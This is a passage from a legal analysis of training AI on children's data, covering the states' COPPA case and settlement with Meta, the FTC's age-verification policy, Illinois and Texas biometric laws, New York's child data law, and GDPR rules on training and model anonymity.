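Both sides asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide an issue without a trial if the important facts are undisputed. Meta had three replies to the training claim.

Meta objected that the claim came too late because the states had not specifically alleged it in their complaint. The judge disagreed. The states had said in the complaint that Meta used personal data to train its recommendation algorithms and, separately, that Meta used young children's information unlawfully. They had also asked Meta about training in January and February 2025 and set out the full claim that October.

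The Act applies to an operator that "has actual knowledge that it is collecting" a child's information. Because the verb is in the present tense, Meta argued that the Act does not apply to information a company collected before it knew the user was a child. The COPPA Rule adds "or maintaining", but Meta said the FTC had no authority to add those words.

The judge found Meta's position "untenable" on the words of the Act alone, so she saw no need to decide whether the FTC had gone too far. The Act requires parental consent for the "collection, use, or disclosure" of children's information. It does not say that this requirement applies only if the company verified a child's age before collecting the information. In her view, Meta's interpretation would make the provision meaningless, because a company has to collect something about its users to find out how old they are.

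That last step goes too far, because even on Meta's interpretation, a company would be liable for whatever it continued to collect after learning that a user was a child. The word "use" supports the ruling better, since training on an old video is a new use of it. The judge also cited FTC guidance that a company's duties to notify parents and get their consent begin when it later determines that a user is under 13. Meta would then have to ask the girl's parents for permission or stop using her videos. Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, and because the case settled, an appeals court is unlikely to review it.

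A Meta representative testified that the company trains machine-learning models on all user data, including teenagers'. Other testimony suggested that Meta was likely to use data before deleting it. Meta replied that it does not train on data from suspended accounts because it marks that data "not intended for business purposes".

The judge ruled for neither side on this point because the states had enough evidence to go to trial but not enough to win without one. She did not decide whether Meta had trained generative AI, or any other model, on the data of children it had identified. The testimony describes Meta's general practice, not what went into a particular model. Meta's label would be a good answer if its training software skips everything labeled. Records of what the software read could have shown whether it does, but the settlement came before the court made any finding.

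The states did win one ruling outright, that Meta had not notified parents, sought their consent or given them a way to review their children's data. The judge called this lack of compliance "obvious", but it would be unlawful only if COPPA applied to Meta. She left that question for trial because it depended on whether parts of the platforms were directed to children or Meta had actual knowledge of users under 13.

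She also found that Meta collects personal information from all its users, including any under 13, since everyone must give an email address or phone number. That was enough, so she did not rule on faces and voices, which the COPPA Rule also covers.

The judge also refused to rule out disgorgement, an order to hand over profits from unlawful conduct. As evidence that children's data had value to Meta, the states cited an internal document stating that "increasing model training data drives value". Disgorgement in this sense does not require a company to delete a model.

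### Why actual knowledge was left for trial

Proving actual knowledge requires more than showing that a company should have known. The states could do this with circumstantial evidence, or they could prove willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth. They relied on four situations.

| Situation | The states' argument | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A user changes their birth date to one under 13 | The user has told Meta their age | Many of these users are committing fraud and want Meta to delete the evidence |
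| A moderator suspends an account | The moderator has seen that the user is a child | Moderators must suspend an account if they are unsure |
| Meta's data link an account to one it has suspended | Meta ignored the link to avoid knowing | Linked accounts can belong to different people, such as a parent and a teenager |
| Meta deletes a suspended account | Meta has concluded that the user is a child | The user only failed to appeal successfully |

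The judge sent all four to trial. The states' best evidence of willful blindness was an internal memo from 2020. According to the memo, Meta had made enforcement against under-13s a lower priority because knowing about them put its COPPA compliance at risk, which "incentivizes not knowing". Another passage concerned soft matching, in which software predicts that two accounts belong to the same person. Its author thought it would be hard to defend using these matches for advertising but not for finding underage users. Meta replied that the matches are only probabilities and are often unreliable for individual users.

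Meta's best evidence was an employee's report that 70% of the accounts that changed their birth date to show an age under 13 seemed to be involved in fraud. The judge pointed out that Meta did not claim all of them were. If the 70% is right, any one of these accounts is more likely to belong to a fraudster than to a child, but Meta could be almost certain that the group included many children. COPPA requires knowledge of collecting information from "a child", and the order did not settle whether knowing that a group includes many children would be enough.

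A company that is unsure whether a user is a child has a better excuse for leaving the account open than for training on its data. If Meta deletes an adult's account by mistake, the adult can lose years of messages and photographs, so Meta has reason to allow appeals. Leaving the same account out of a training set does the adult no harm and makes very little difference to Meta, because it has so many others. A company could exclude every suspended account from training without deciding which ones belong to children, and Meta says it excludes them all.

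### What Meta may keep under the settlement

On 26 August 2026, a coalition of 51 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, announced a settlement with Meta worth up to $17 billion over ten years. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists its main terms, including a two-hour daily limit for teenagers that only a parent can lift. The judge signed the consent judgment the same day, making the settlement enforceable in court, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

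Under the settlement, Meta has a year to apply some form of age check to every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states. It must also look for children under 13 and remove them. Meta may keep data on known under-13s, and data it collects solely to check ages, only for the "minimum period required to determine a user's age status". It must then queue the data for deletion at once and delete it "in a reasonable period of time". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that published the data clauses in its analysis of the settlement, points out that they set no fixed deadline for deletion (EFF, 2026).

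As an exception, Meta may keep under-13s' data to the extent it needs the data to develop, train, test and measure a "U13 Age Model", software that predicts which users are under 13. It must protect identifiable data under its highest security standards and keep them at the "coarsest viable granularity". It may not use the data for advertising, marketing or "algorithmic optimization", or for any other purpose unless the law requires it.

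The clause uses the COPPA Rule's definition of personal information, so the exception can cover photographs, voice recordings and voiceprints. Meta could train the model on the ten-year-old's singing videos if it needed them. The requirement to keep data coarse might lead Meta to save something less revealing, such as an estimate of her age from each video, but the clause does not define "viable".

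A 90-day deadline in the same clause applies only to records of which age check a user went through, and it starts when Meta no longer needs those records. The children's data have no such deadline. Meta could argue that it needs old examples for as long as it keeps improving the model, and most of the judgment's obligations last ten years. The clause also does not mention models that Meta trained on children's data before the settlement.

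According to *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture*, an analysis in the legal trade publication ComplexDiscovery, Meta must build and test a prototype model within a year. In the second and third years, it must set enforcement targets and use the model across all accounts to help meet them. An independent auditor checks how Meta counts the under-13 accounts it removes. Meta must also give the auditor yearly data on its soft-matching software, whose reliability was disputed in the lawsuit.

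### What the states gave up

Under the judge's June ruling, keeping a known child's data without parental consent to train the age model could violate COPPA. The attorneys general therefore released Meta from past, present and future claims over this practice, under COPPA and similar state laws. The release covers only data Meta keeps solely to improve how it detects and removes users under 13. Meta's duty to build the prototype depends on this release.

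The release would not protect Meta if it trained a chatbot on the same videos. An outsider would struggle to detect this, because Meta would already hold the videos lawfully. The auditor would be better able than a parent to discover the misuse, because the auditor can ask for internal records relevant to Meta's compliance.

The release binds only the attorneys general who gave it. Florida, New Mexico and Texas did not join, although Texas reached its own agreement with Meta. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that claims by individuals and schools also survive. But COPPA gives families no right to sue, so they would have to rely on other laws. The release would not protect another company that built the same kind of model.

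The FTC is not a party either, so it could still sue Meta for keeping children's data to train the age model. Meta depends on a policy the FTC had announced six months earlier for protection from such a suit.

### The FTC's policy on age checks

To find out whether a visitor is a child, a service may have to scan their face or ask for an identity document. If the visitor is a child, the service has collected personal information before a parent could consent. The FTC issued a policy to address this problem on 25 February 2026, which the law firm Cooley describes in *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026). In January, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said that COPPA should not impede the "most child protective technology to emerge in decades", according to the law firm Pillsbury.

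In the FTC's *COPPA* enforcement policy statement on age verification, the agency promises not to take action against a company that collects, uses or discloses personal information without parental consent "for the purpose of determining a user's age". The promise covers general-audience services and those that include children without mainly targeting them, but not products such as talking toys for young children. The company must meet these conditions:

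- It uses the information only to determine age.
- It shares the information only with companies that it has reason to trust and that promise in writing to protect it, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly.
- It deletes the information promptly once it has served that purpose.
- It explains in its privacy policy what it collects.
- It takes reasonable security measures.
- It takes reasonable steps to choose a method that is likely to be accurate.

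The company must also comply with COPPA in every other respect.

Scanning the ten-year-old's face to estimate her age fits this description, but keeping her videos to teach software to recognise other children fits it much less well. Meta could argue that training also helps determine "a user's age", because the FTC did not specify that the user must be the person whose information the company holds. But she posted the videos to share them, and Meta did not collect them to check her age. The condition that the information be deleted promptly also makes little sense for a training set that Meta may want to keep for years.

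The condition about complying with the rest of COPPA could be an even greater problem for Meta. The judge found that Meta had given parents no notice and sought no consent. If COPPA applied and Meta continued this practice, it would not qualify for the FTC's promise. Meta could try to meet the condition by promptly removing under-13s and deleting their other data, but it would still be relying on a generous interpretation.

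The FTC can also easily withdraw the statement, which creates no legal rights and lasts only until the agency withdraws it or changes the COPPA Rule. The commissioners approved it 2–0 and said they intended to review the rule. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta's duty to build the prototype also depends on the statement remaining in effect, so a withdrawal could release Meta from that duty.

The policy only partly removes the incentive described in Meta's 2020 memo. IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* reports that an executive at Yoti, a company that sells age checks, has written that an "actual knowledge" paradox may now begin to ease. Companies risked breaking COPPA if they checked ages but could claim ignorance if they didn't. The policy makes checking less legally risky, but the FTC also says that a check identifying a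 user as 11 gives the company actual knowledge, so it must then comply with COPPA. A company that never checks can still say it didn't know, unless someone proves willful blindness.

### Should Meta be allowed to train on these children's data?

The best argument for the exception is that software cannot learn to find children without examples of children. Birth dates are a poor source of examples, because the children Meta most needs to find have lied about theirs. Accounts whose birth date was changed to show an age under 13 are also a poor source if most of them belong to fraudsters. The most useful examples are accounts that a person has reviewed and confirmed as a child's, but Meta would have to delete those under a strict duty to delete. Meta also needs these accounts to test how many children the model misses.

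Recruiting families who consent, as the MyST researchers did, would be a partial substitute. Volunteers could supply faces and voices, but they could not easily show how a child behaves on Instagram while pretending to be 14, and that behaviour may be what reveals that the child is younger.

The limits on this use are also fairly ordinary. Philip Yannella, a privacy lawyer quoted in ComplexDiscovery, compared them with the way companies keep some data to verify they have carried out deletion requests.

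Privacy groups have objected mainly to the age checks on everyone else. In its first statement on the settlement, EFF argued that it requires Meta to collect more personal information from users of all ages and exposes them to data breaches and government requests. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord said an attack on one of its suppliers might have exposed identity documents of about 70,000 users, which the supplier held to review appeals about age. The Center for Democracy and Technology objected to "invasive age assurance" for all users in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center credited years of pressure for the settlement, but its lawyer Tom McBrien said more was needed to address Meta's "abusive underlying data practices".

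None of these statements deals directly with training on under-13s' data, and EFF's longer analysis expressly leaves out the under-13 provisions. The exception also has a serious weakness, because it does not require Meta to tell the ten-year-old's parents that it has kept her data or to ask their permission. They may learn that Meta has closed her account and reasonably assume that her videos are gone.

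A fixed deadline for deleting each child's data, such as a year, would reduce the problem with little downside. Meta will keep finding new underage accounts, so it could train on more recent examples. It might need to keep a small set for longer to compare successive versions of the model. The settlement lets the parties discuss changes to the clause, although it mentions such changes as a way to make the age checks more effective while preserving the limits on data.

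## What do US state biometric laws add?

Families can't sue a company under COPPA, and its protection ends when a child turns 13. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers voiceprints and face scans of people of any age, and lets those people sue. Texas has a similar law, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and since January 2026 it has exempted most AI training.

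### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) requires a company to obtain a written release before it collects anyone's biometric identifier. The company must first explain in writing what it is collecting, for what "specific purpose", and how long it will keep and use the identifier. An electronic signature is enough. For a child, a "legally authorized representative", normally a parent, can receive the notice and sign. The Act sets no age at which a teenager can sign alone, so a careful company would ask a parent to sign for anyone under 18.

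The Act also limits retention. A company must destroy the identifier once the initial purpose for collecting it has been achieved, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The three-year limit may explain why Miko's policy allows the toy maker to keep biometric data for up to three years after last use. Because the first deadline depends on the initial purpose, a company that collected a girl's voiceprint only to recognise her when she speaks couldn't extend the deadline by later deciding to train on it.

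Another section bans companies from selling or otherwise profiting from biometric identifiers, even with the person's consent. It is debatable whether selling a model trained on a voiceprint counts as profiting from the voiceprint.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The company may also have to pay their legal fees. The Illinois Supreme Court had ruled that every scan was a separate violation. If a smart speaker computed a child's voiceprint ten times a day for a year, the family could have claimed $3.65 million for negligence. In August 2024 the state amended the Act so that repeated collection from one person by the same method counts as one violation, which would reduce the family's claim to $1,000.

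In April 2026, a federal appeals court applied the 2024 amendment's limit on damages under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) to lawsuits that were already under way when the amendment passed (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). Large group claims are still expensive. If a court found that Amazon had intentionally violated BIPA in the Illinois case over Alexa voiceprints, damages of $5,000 for each of the 1.2 million people would total $6 billion.

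### Is a training recording a voiceprint?

BIPA includes voiceprints in its list of biometric identifiers but does not define them. It excludes photographs from that list but does not mention audio recordings. A company that trains a speech recogniser on recordings can therefore argue that it never made a voiceprint because it never tried to identify anyone. The COPPA Rule avoids this problem for younger children by covering audio files separately.

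Meta has made a version of this argument against Natalie Delgado, an Illinois woman who dictated messages and made audio calls on its Messenger app. She sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had created her voiceprint without a release. According to the California federal court's *Order Re: Discovery Dispute* (2025), Meta said that even if it had technology that could turn recordings into other data capable of identifying someone, that alone would not make BIPA apply.

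In May 2026, Judge Susan Illston refused to end the case without a trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* reports that she asked whether Meta could identify Delgado from her voice data, not whether it had done so. Delgado had evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and software that estimates which accounts belong to the same person. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires formal enrolment, but declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

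Meta had won an earlier case on the same test. A man who did not use Facebook sued over "face signatures" that Meta had computed from his friends' photographs. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found that the signatures could not identify a person and so were not biometric identifiers. The outcome under this test depends on what a company's systems can do.

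Meta asked for permission to appeal Illston's ruling immediately, according to MLex's *Meta files reply in support of quick appeal in US case* (2026). Its argument fits the ordinary meaning of "voiceprint", since a recording that software could turn into a voiceprint is not yet one. But if Meta is right, a company could stockpile children's recordings without a release. That kind of risk led the FTC to reject narrower wording in the COPPA Rule.

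On Illston's reading, a company could need a release even if it uses children's recordings only to train a speech recogniser, provided it stores them under the children's account names and has software that recognises speakers. A developer who trains on the MyST recordings, which carry no names, has a better defence because a voiceprint computed from one would not reveal which pupil was speaking. The finished recogniser is even less likely to be covered, since it normally produces words and not the speaker's identity.

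A group of journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued Google, Meta, Amazon and other companies in May 2026 on the broader theory that training a voice model itself involves extracting voiceprints. Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) says that Meta needed a release from each speaker before training on their recordings, and that it used recordings of millions of speakers. The plaintiffs are adults, but their theory would apply equally to a child speaking in a scraped video. If the plaintiffs win, developers could hardly use such audio from Illinois lawfully, because they rarely know whose voice it is.

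Plaintiffs first have to show that the companies used their recordings. Kaamel, a compliance company, points out that public information does not establish which recordings went into Google's training data. A family would have the same problem. Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit* reports that in August 2026 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a BIPA suit against Samsung because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company had their data. A toy maker that keeps face templates only on the toy might have a similar defence.

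A child might be able to sue even if nobody set up a voice ID for her. One plaintiff in the Illinois Alexa case had never set one up, and Amazon argued that it could not possibly identify a "total stranger". The judge let her claim continue, according to Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed*. This early ruling did not establish that Amazon had made a voiceprint of her.

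### Pupils' voices and faces in Google's school software

The main BIPA case about children concerned Google Workspace for Education, a set of programs that many schools use on Chromebook laptops. Two children sued Google through their father in November 2020, and a third joined later. They alleged that the company had scanned pupils' faces and recorded their voiceprints without consent, according to Legal Newsline. Google denied wrongdoing.

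A 2022 ruling for Google could weaken BIPA for younger children. IAPP's *Google may still face penalties after BIPA violation claims dismissed* (2022) reported that a federal judge dismissed one of the claims after Google argued that COPPA superseded the state law. COPPA bars states from imposing liability inconsistent with it. A family could answer that a right to sue over conduct COPPA also forbids is consistent with COPPA, and the Ninth Circuit accepted similar reasoning in Jones v. Google, a case about YouTube. Google's argument should not affect teenagers, because COPPA doesn't cover them.

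The two sides settled for $8.75 million, and a county judge gave final approval on 17 October 2025, according to Bursor & Fisher's *Google Education Privacy Settlement Approved* (2025). The settlement covers Illinois residents who, while attending school in the state at any time since March 2015, had a voice or face model created or had Voice Match or Face Match turned on in their school account.

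A "voice model" here means a template of one pupil's voice, not a speech recogniser trained on many pupils. The *Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires Google to tell Illinois users who newly enrol in either feature that it may create a voice model, and why. If Google keeps the model on its servers more than temporarily, it must also estimate how long it will keep it. Google may not sell, lease or trade the models, and must protect them with reasonable security.

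The agreement's relief terms do not require Google to delete existing templates or any AI model trained on pupils' data. In return for the payment, the pupils gave up claims over the use of biometric data and of "any data derived from" their use of the school software. That wording is broad enough to cover past training, although the lawsuit was mainly about collecting and storing the templates.

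The consent term is also weaker than it looks, because Google must ask "the user" to agree before it turns the feature on, and in a school account the user is the pupil. BIPA calls for a release from the person or their representative, and a ten-year-old's click on "agree" is a poor substitute for a parent's consent. The settlement allows Google to ask parents but does not expressly require it to.

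Court documents estimated payments of $30 to $100 per person, and the lawyers could request up to 40% of the fund. OpenClassActions, a website about settlement claims, reports much higher payments in *Google BIPA Settlement Payouts Reach $474.57 Per Person*. If that figure is right, even the whole fund would have covered fewer than 18,500 people. The right to sue is less useful if most eligible families never file a claim.

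BIPA may not cover every school product. It exempts government agencies, as well as contractors while they work for a state agency or "local unit of government". A company that supplies a public school might claim this exemption, although it is debatable whether a school district counts as a local unit of government.

### Texas exempts most AI training

The Texas Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act also requires consent before a company captures a voiceprint or a record of someone's face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to MediaPost's *Google To Pay $1.375 Billion To Resolve Texas Privacy Battle*. The Texas Legislature amended it in 2025 through the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

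| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Anyone whose rights a company violates | The attorney general |
| Amount per violation | $1,000 or $5,000, or actual losses if higher | Up to $25,000 |
| AI training | No exemption | Exempt unless a system is used to identify a specific person |
| Source | Illinois General Assembly | MediaPost; Texas Legislature |

The Texas exemption covers "the training, processing, or storage of biometric identifiers" involved in developing or offering AI. A company could compute voiceprints from Texan teenagers' speech and use them to train a speech recogniser without asking for consent. In Texas, it doesn't need to argue that a recording is not a voiceprint. COPPA still requires a parent's consent if the company collected the recordings online from children under 13.

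The exemption does not cover systems used for "uniquely identifying a specific individual", so software that recognises an enrolled child's voice would not qualify. A general voice model is harder to classify, because its developer may not know during training that a customer will later use it to recognise pupils. The law does not specify whether the developer would then lose the exemption.

The law is clearer about reuse of the voiceprint itself. If a company captures a voiceprint for training and later uses it for a commercial purpose outside the exemptions, the rules on possessing and destroying biometric identifiers apply, along with the penalties.

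The amendment also states that a person has not consented just because a picture of them is on the internet, unless they made it public themselves. This gives some protection to a child whose father posted her photograph, but under the exemption a developer who uses it only for training doesn't need consent. A ten-year-old who posts her own videos is less protected, because the wording makes no exception for children and a company might argue that she consented by posting them.

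A separate exemption covers AI used to prevent or investigate security incidents, harassment and illegal activity, even if the software identifies people. One Texas county had asked the attorney general whether a school district's vendor could provide certain security features under the old law, according to the Security Industry Association's *Groundbreaking Texas AI Law Also Brings Needed Clarity* (2025). The trade group welcomed the exemption as a clarification. It may allow a security company to scan pupils' faces without consent under this law.

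Texas has nevertheless obtained far more money than the Illinois pupils did. In 2022, it accused Google of collecting millions of voiceprints and records of face geometry through Google Photos, Google Assistant and the Nest Hub Max, a smart display with a camera (Associated Press, 2025). Google agreed in May 2025 to pay $1.375 billion, and the settlement became final on 31 October. The settlement also covered claims about location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much of the money was for biometric data.

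Google said the settlement required no new product changes and concerned policies it had changed long before, according to California Insider's *Google to Pay $1.4 Billion to Texas, Settle Data Privacy Case*. The payment may deter other companies, but Google's account suggests it did not have to retrain or delete a model. The new exemption probably would not protect features that recognise people by voice or face, but it would make a future Texas case about training alone much harder.

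### New York's limits on using teenagers' data

New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since 20 June 2025, applies to personal data generally, so a teenager doesn't have to prove that a recording is a voiceprint. It covers users under 18 if an online service is aimed at minors or knows their age. For users aged 13 to 17, the service may process personal data only if strictly necessary for a purpose listed in the Act or if the teenager gives informed consent. For younger children, the Act follows COPPA.

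One permitted purpose is running the company's internal business, but the Act excludes research and development from this. A company that wants to train a new speech recogniser on a 15-year-old's recordings would therefore probably need her consent. It could argue that improving the product she already uses is part of providing it, but the "strictly necessary" standard makes that argument difficult when the product works without her recordings. Like the Texas law, the Act leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

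Illinois also has a Student Online Personal Protection Act, which requires school software suppliers to make agreements with schools. In the Google case, the judge said the company might have violated it. The Act protects teenagers as well as younger pupils, but it relies on schools to negotiate and check what a supplier does with pupils' data.

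## What do European and UK law require?

Europe has no separate children's privacy statute like COPPA, although some companies imply one by advertising children's apps as "GDPR-K compliant". A company that wants to train on a European child's recordings has to follow the whole GDPR, which protects people of every age and mentions children in only a few places. The GDPR also covers data that a company got from someone else, such as a photograph that a father posted and a dataset builder copied.

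### Which legal basis fits training

Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for each purpose for which personal data is processed. A company that wants to train AI usually considers consent, a contract that makes the processing necessary, or its own legitimate interests. It can rely on legitimate interests without asking for consent, unless the interests of the people whose data it uses outweigh its own.

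The parental consent rule in Article 8 applies only if the company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child. Each country can set the age below which a parent must consent, from 13 to 16. Ireland kept the default of 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13. The company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed, but the GDPR, unlike the COPPA Rule, does not list approved methods.

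A company can't avoid asking for consent by writing training into its terms of sale. In its guidelines on voice assistants, the EDPB accepted a contract as the legal basis for using data to answer a user's request, but not for using it in training. It reasoned that an assistant already works when the customer buys it, so the company can fulfil the contract without improving the assistant.

Companies that make speakers or toys will find it hard to rely on legitimate interests because the ePrivacy Directive also protects information on people's devices. Under Article 5(3), a company needs consent to take information from a device unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for. Answering a child's question fits that exception. The EDPB says any other purpose needs consent, and consent will then generally be the right GDPR basis for later uses of the data as well. If the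 child is below the national age for giving consent, the company needs it from a parent.

A toy maker could argue that Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive doesn't cover training, because it took the audio from the toy only to answer the child and later trained on a copy on its own server. The article's wording gives this argument some support, but the EDPB holds that companies may not use Article 6 of the GDPR to lower the protection the directive gives. The argument is also weak if the company already planned to train on the recordings when it collected them.

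### Weighing a company's interests against a child's

Legitimate interests matter more for material that people have posted online. The fullest guidance is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish data protection authority requested. It sets out a three-step test, and a company must pass every step.

The company must first have an interest that is lawful, precisely stated and real. "Making our recogniser more accurate for five-year-olds" would probably pass, while "developing future AI products" should fail because it is too vague.

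The company must then show that it needs the data. If it could achieve the purpose just as effectively in a less intrusive way, the processing is not necessary. Regulators should pay particular attention to the amount of data. In the MyST results, the first ten hours of children's speech brought most of the improvement, so a company that wants 10,000 hours of customers' recordings would have to explain what the other 9,990 add and why paid volunteers could not supply them. The possibility of using synthetic speech instead is a weaker objection, because it gave less than half the improvement that real recordings did.

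Finally, the company's interest must outweigh the interests and rights of the people in the data. Article 6 says those people's interests and rights may prevail "in particular where the data subject is a child". The EDPB says the seriousness of the risks depends on factors including whether the person is a child, how much data is involved, and whether the company has combined it with other data. It also cites a 2023 judgment about Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that improving a product could justify very extensive processing that users did not expect, "particularly in the case where that user is a child". The judgment does not rule out training on children's data, but a company that relies on product improvement to justify it starts with a weak case.

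Much depends on what people could reasonably expect. The EDPB says that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself make people expect it. The EDPB does not explain whose expectations count when a child is too young to have any about AI training. A regulator would presumably ask what the parents expected, and many parents would be surprised to learn that their child's data was used this way.

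If the balance seems to go against the company, it can add safeguards. The EDPB suggests leaving time between collecting the data and training on them so that people can object, offering an unconditional opt-out, and deleting data on request even when the law does not require it. Steps the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards.

### Old recordings, storage and impact assessments

A company that already holds children's recordings has to consider whether training a model on them is compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists the factors to consider: the link between the two purposes, the context, the nature of the data, the consequences for the child, and safeguards. Training a toy's own speech recogniser is clearly linked to the original purpose of answering the child's questions. But the recordings come from a child's bedroom, and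 parents who bought a toy may not expect them to be used for training. Compatibility would be much harder to show if the company sold the recogniser to others. If the company originally relied on consent for a narrower purpose, it generally needs new consent for training.

The GDPR also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. The EDPB tells them to ask whether they still need the voice recording once they have the transcript, and for what purpose. It says that storing recordings indefinitely breaks the storage rule even if users can delete them. Amazon's default of keeping children's recordings indefinitely, the subject of the US lawsuit, would have broken that rule.

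A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before starting anything likely to pose a high risk. This is a written analysis of why the company needs the data, what could go wrong and how it will reduce the risks. The EDPB considers that voice assistants very probably need one, partly because they use new technology and process data about vulnerable people. If serious risks remain, the company must consult its regulator before it begins. COPPA has no equivalent step.

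### When a recording becomes special category data

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, such as information about health or religion. It covers biometric data only when a company processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A voiceprint that a smart speaker computes to tell a child from her brother meets that condition. A stored recording of her asking for a joke doesn't, and neither do the acoustic features that a speech recogniser computes to find out what she said.

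The European test therefore depends on the company's purpose, whereas the judge in Delgado's case against Meta under the Illinois law asked what the company's systems were able to do. An archive of recordings that could easily be turned into voiceprints might require a release in Illinois but remain ordinary personal data in Europe, still subject to the usual duties.

The EDPB thinks that a company may recognise users by voice only with their explicit consent, and that it must offer another way to identify them so that the choice is free. It recommends starting recognition only when the user asks for it, because continuous analysis would compare the voices of everyone in the room.

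Children's recordings can also be special category data because of what the child says. For example, "I can't eat that, I've got diabetes" is health information. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling that Article 9 applies to a whole set of data if even one item is sensitive and the data were collected together in a way that made them impossible to separate at the time. Thousands of hours of children talking to a toy will almost certainly include a sensitive item. Without explicit consent, a company would struggle to find another exception that fits.

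### Does the trained model contain personal data?

If a model contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, and there is no child's data in it for a parent to have erased. But the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 concludes that models are not always anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even though no weight is a record of a person.

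Under the EDPB's test, a model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of someone extracting their personal data directly from the model or obtaining it through a query, intentionally or not, is "insignificant". Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, taking into account the cost, time and technology available. A model trained on 50,000 children's data would not count as anonymous if it would readily reveal even one child's name and address.

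Some models cannot count as anonymous because they are designed to reproduce personal data. The EDPB's example is a speech generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to imitate their voice. A toy that spoke in a particular child's voice would be another. An ordinary speech recogniser is more likely to count as anonymous because it produces words rather than voices, although it might still have learned an unusual name or street from the transcripts.

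The company has to supply the evidence. Regulators can look at how it selected and filtered the data, whether it used training methods that limit what a model retains about any one person, and how well the model resisted attacks. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A model that anyone can download needs stronger resistance to attacks than a model that only employees can use. If the documents don't show that the company took effective measures, the regulator can find that the company has broken its duty to demonstrate compliance.

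Five months earlier, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had taken a much simpler position. It argued that a language model breaks text into fragments and stores only abstract relationships between them, none of which relates to a particular person. It concluded that storing such a model is not processing personal data. People could still request access, correction or deletion for the inputs and outputs of a system built on the model, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

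Suppose a chatbot repeats a girl's home address, which it learned in training. On the Hamburg view, her parents could demand that the operator stop the chatbot from producing the address, but could not demand a change to the model. On the EDPB's view, the chatbot's output of the address is evidence that the model itself contains her data.

Hamburg's position gives developers certainty and fits how weights work, since nobody can identify a single weight that holds the address. But the GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't require a readable record. An encrypted file, for example, still contains personal data for whoever has the key. If an ordinary user can get the address by asking the model, it is hard to argue that the model doesn't hold it in any form. Hamburg may now agree, since two people who attended a court hearing in May 2025 reported that the commissioner abandoned the earlier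 view there.

### If the company had no right to train

Opinion 28/2024 also covers models that a company trained unlawfully, for example on children's recordings without a valid legal basis. A regulator can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing, or order it to erase the data it used unlawfully. If those data can't be erased separately, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole training set or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, so the regulator weighs the gravity of the breach, the risk to the children, the amount of data and the cost, and can also consider the company's ability to retrain the model.

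If the model still contains personal data and the same company runs it, the original breach may also make running it unlawful. The EDPB says this depends on the facts of each case. If the company relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the breach counts against that justification.

A school publisher that buys the model must itself make an appropriate check that the developer did not build it unlawfully, for example by asking where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach. A publisher that ignored a public ruling against the developer could hardly claim that it didn't know about the breach.

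If the company can prove the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach doesn't make its use unlawful. This gives companies a reason to train models that retain less about individuals, but it also means a company could take children's recordings without permission, remove every trace of individual children from the model, and keep the commercial benefit. The EDPB says regulators can still impose corrective measures for the original training. It is unclear whether these could include deleting an anonymous model, because the opinion lists deletion as a possible measure but also says the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation.

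### What a family can have erased

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased in several situations, including when the company no longer needs it, when they have withdrawn consent, and when the company processed it unlawfully. The right also covers data a company collected in relation to offering an online service directly to a child. According to the GDPR's preamble, someone who consented as a child may not have understood the risks, and can use the right as an adult. A 20-year-old could therefore ask a toy company to delete what she said to one of its toys when she was five.

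It is debatable how much the children's ground adds. It refers to the services described in Article 8, which applies only where the company relies on consent. On a narrow reading, the ground covers only data collected with consent, which the family could have withdrawn anyway. On a broader reading, it covers anything a children's service collected, whatever the legal basis. The broader reading fits the ground's purpose better, since a child understands the risks no better when a company relies on its own interests rather than consent.

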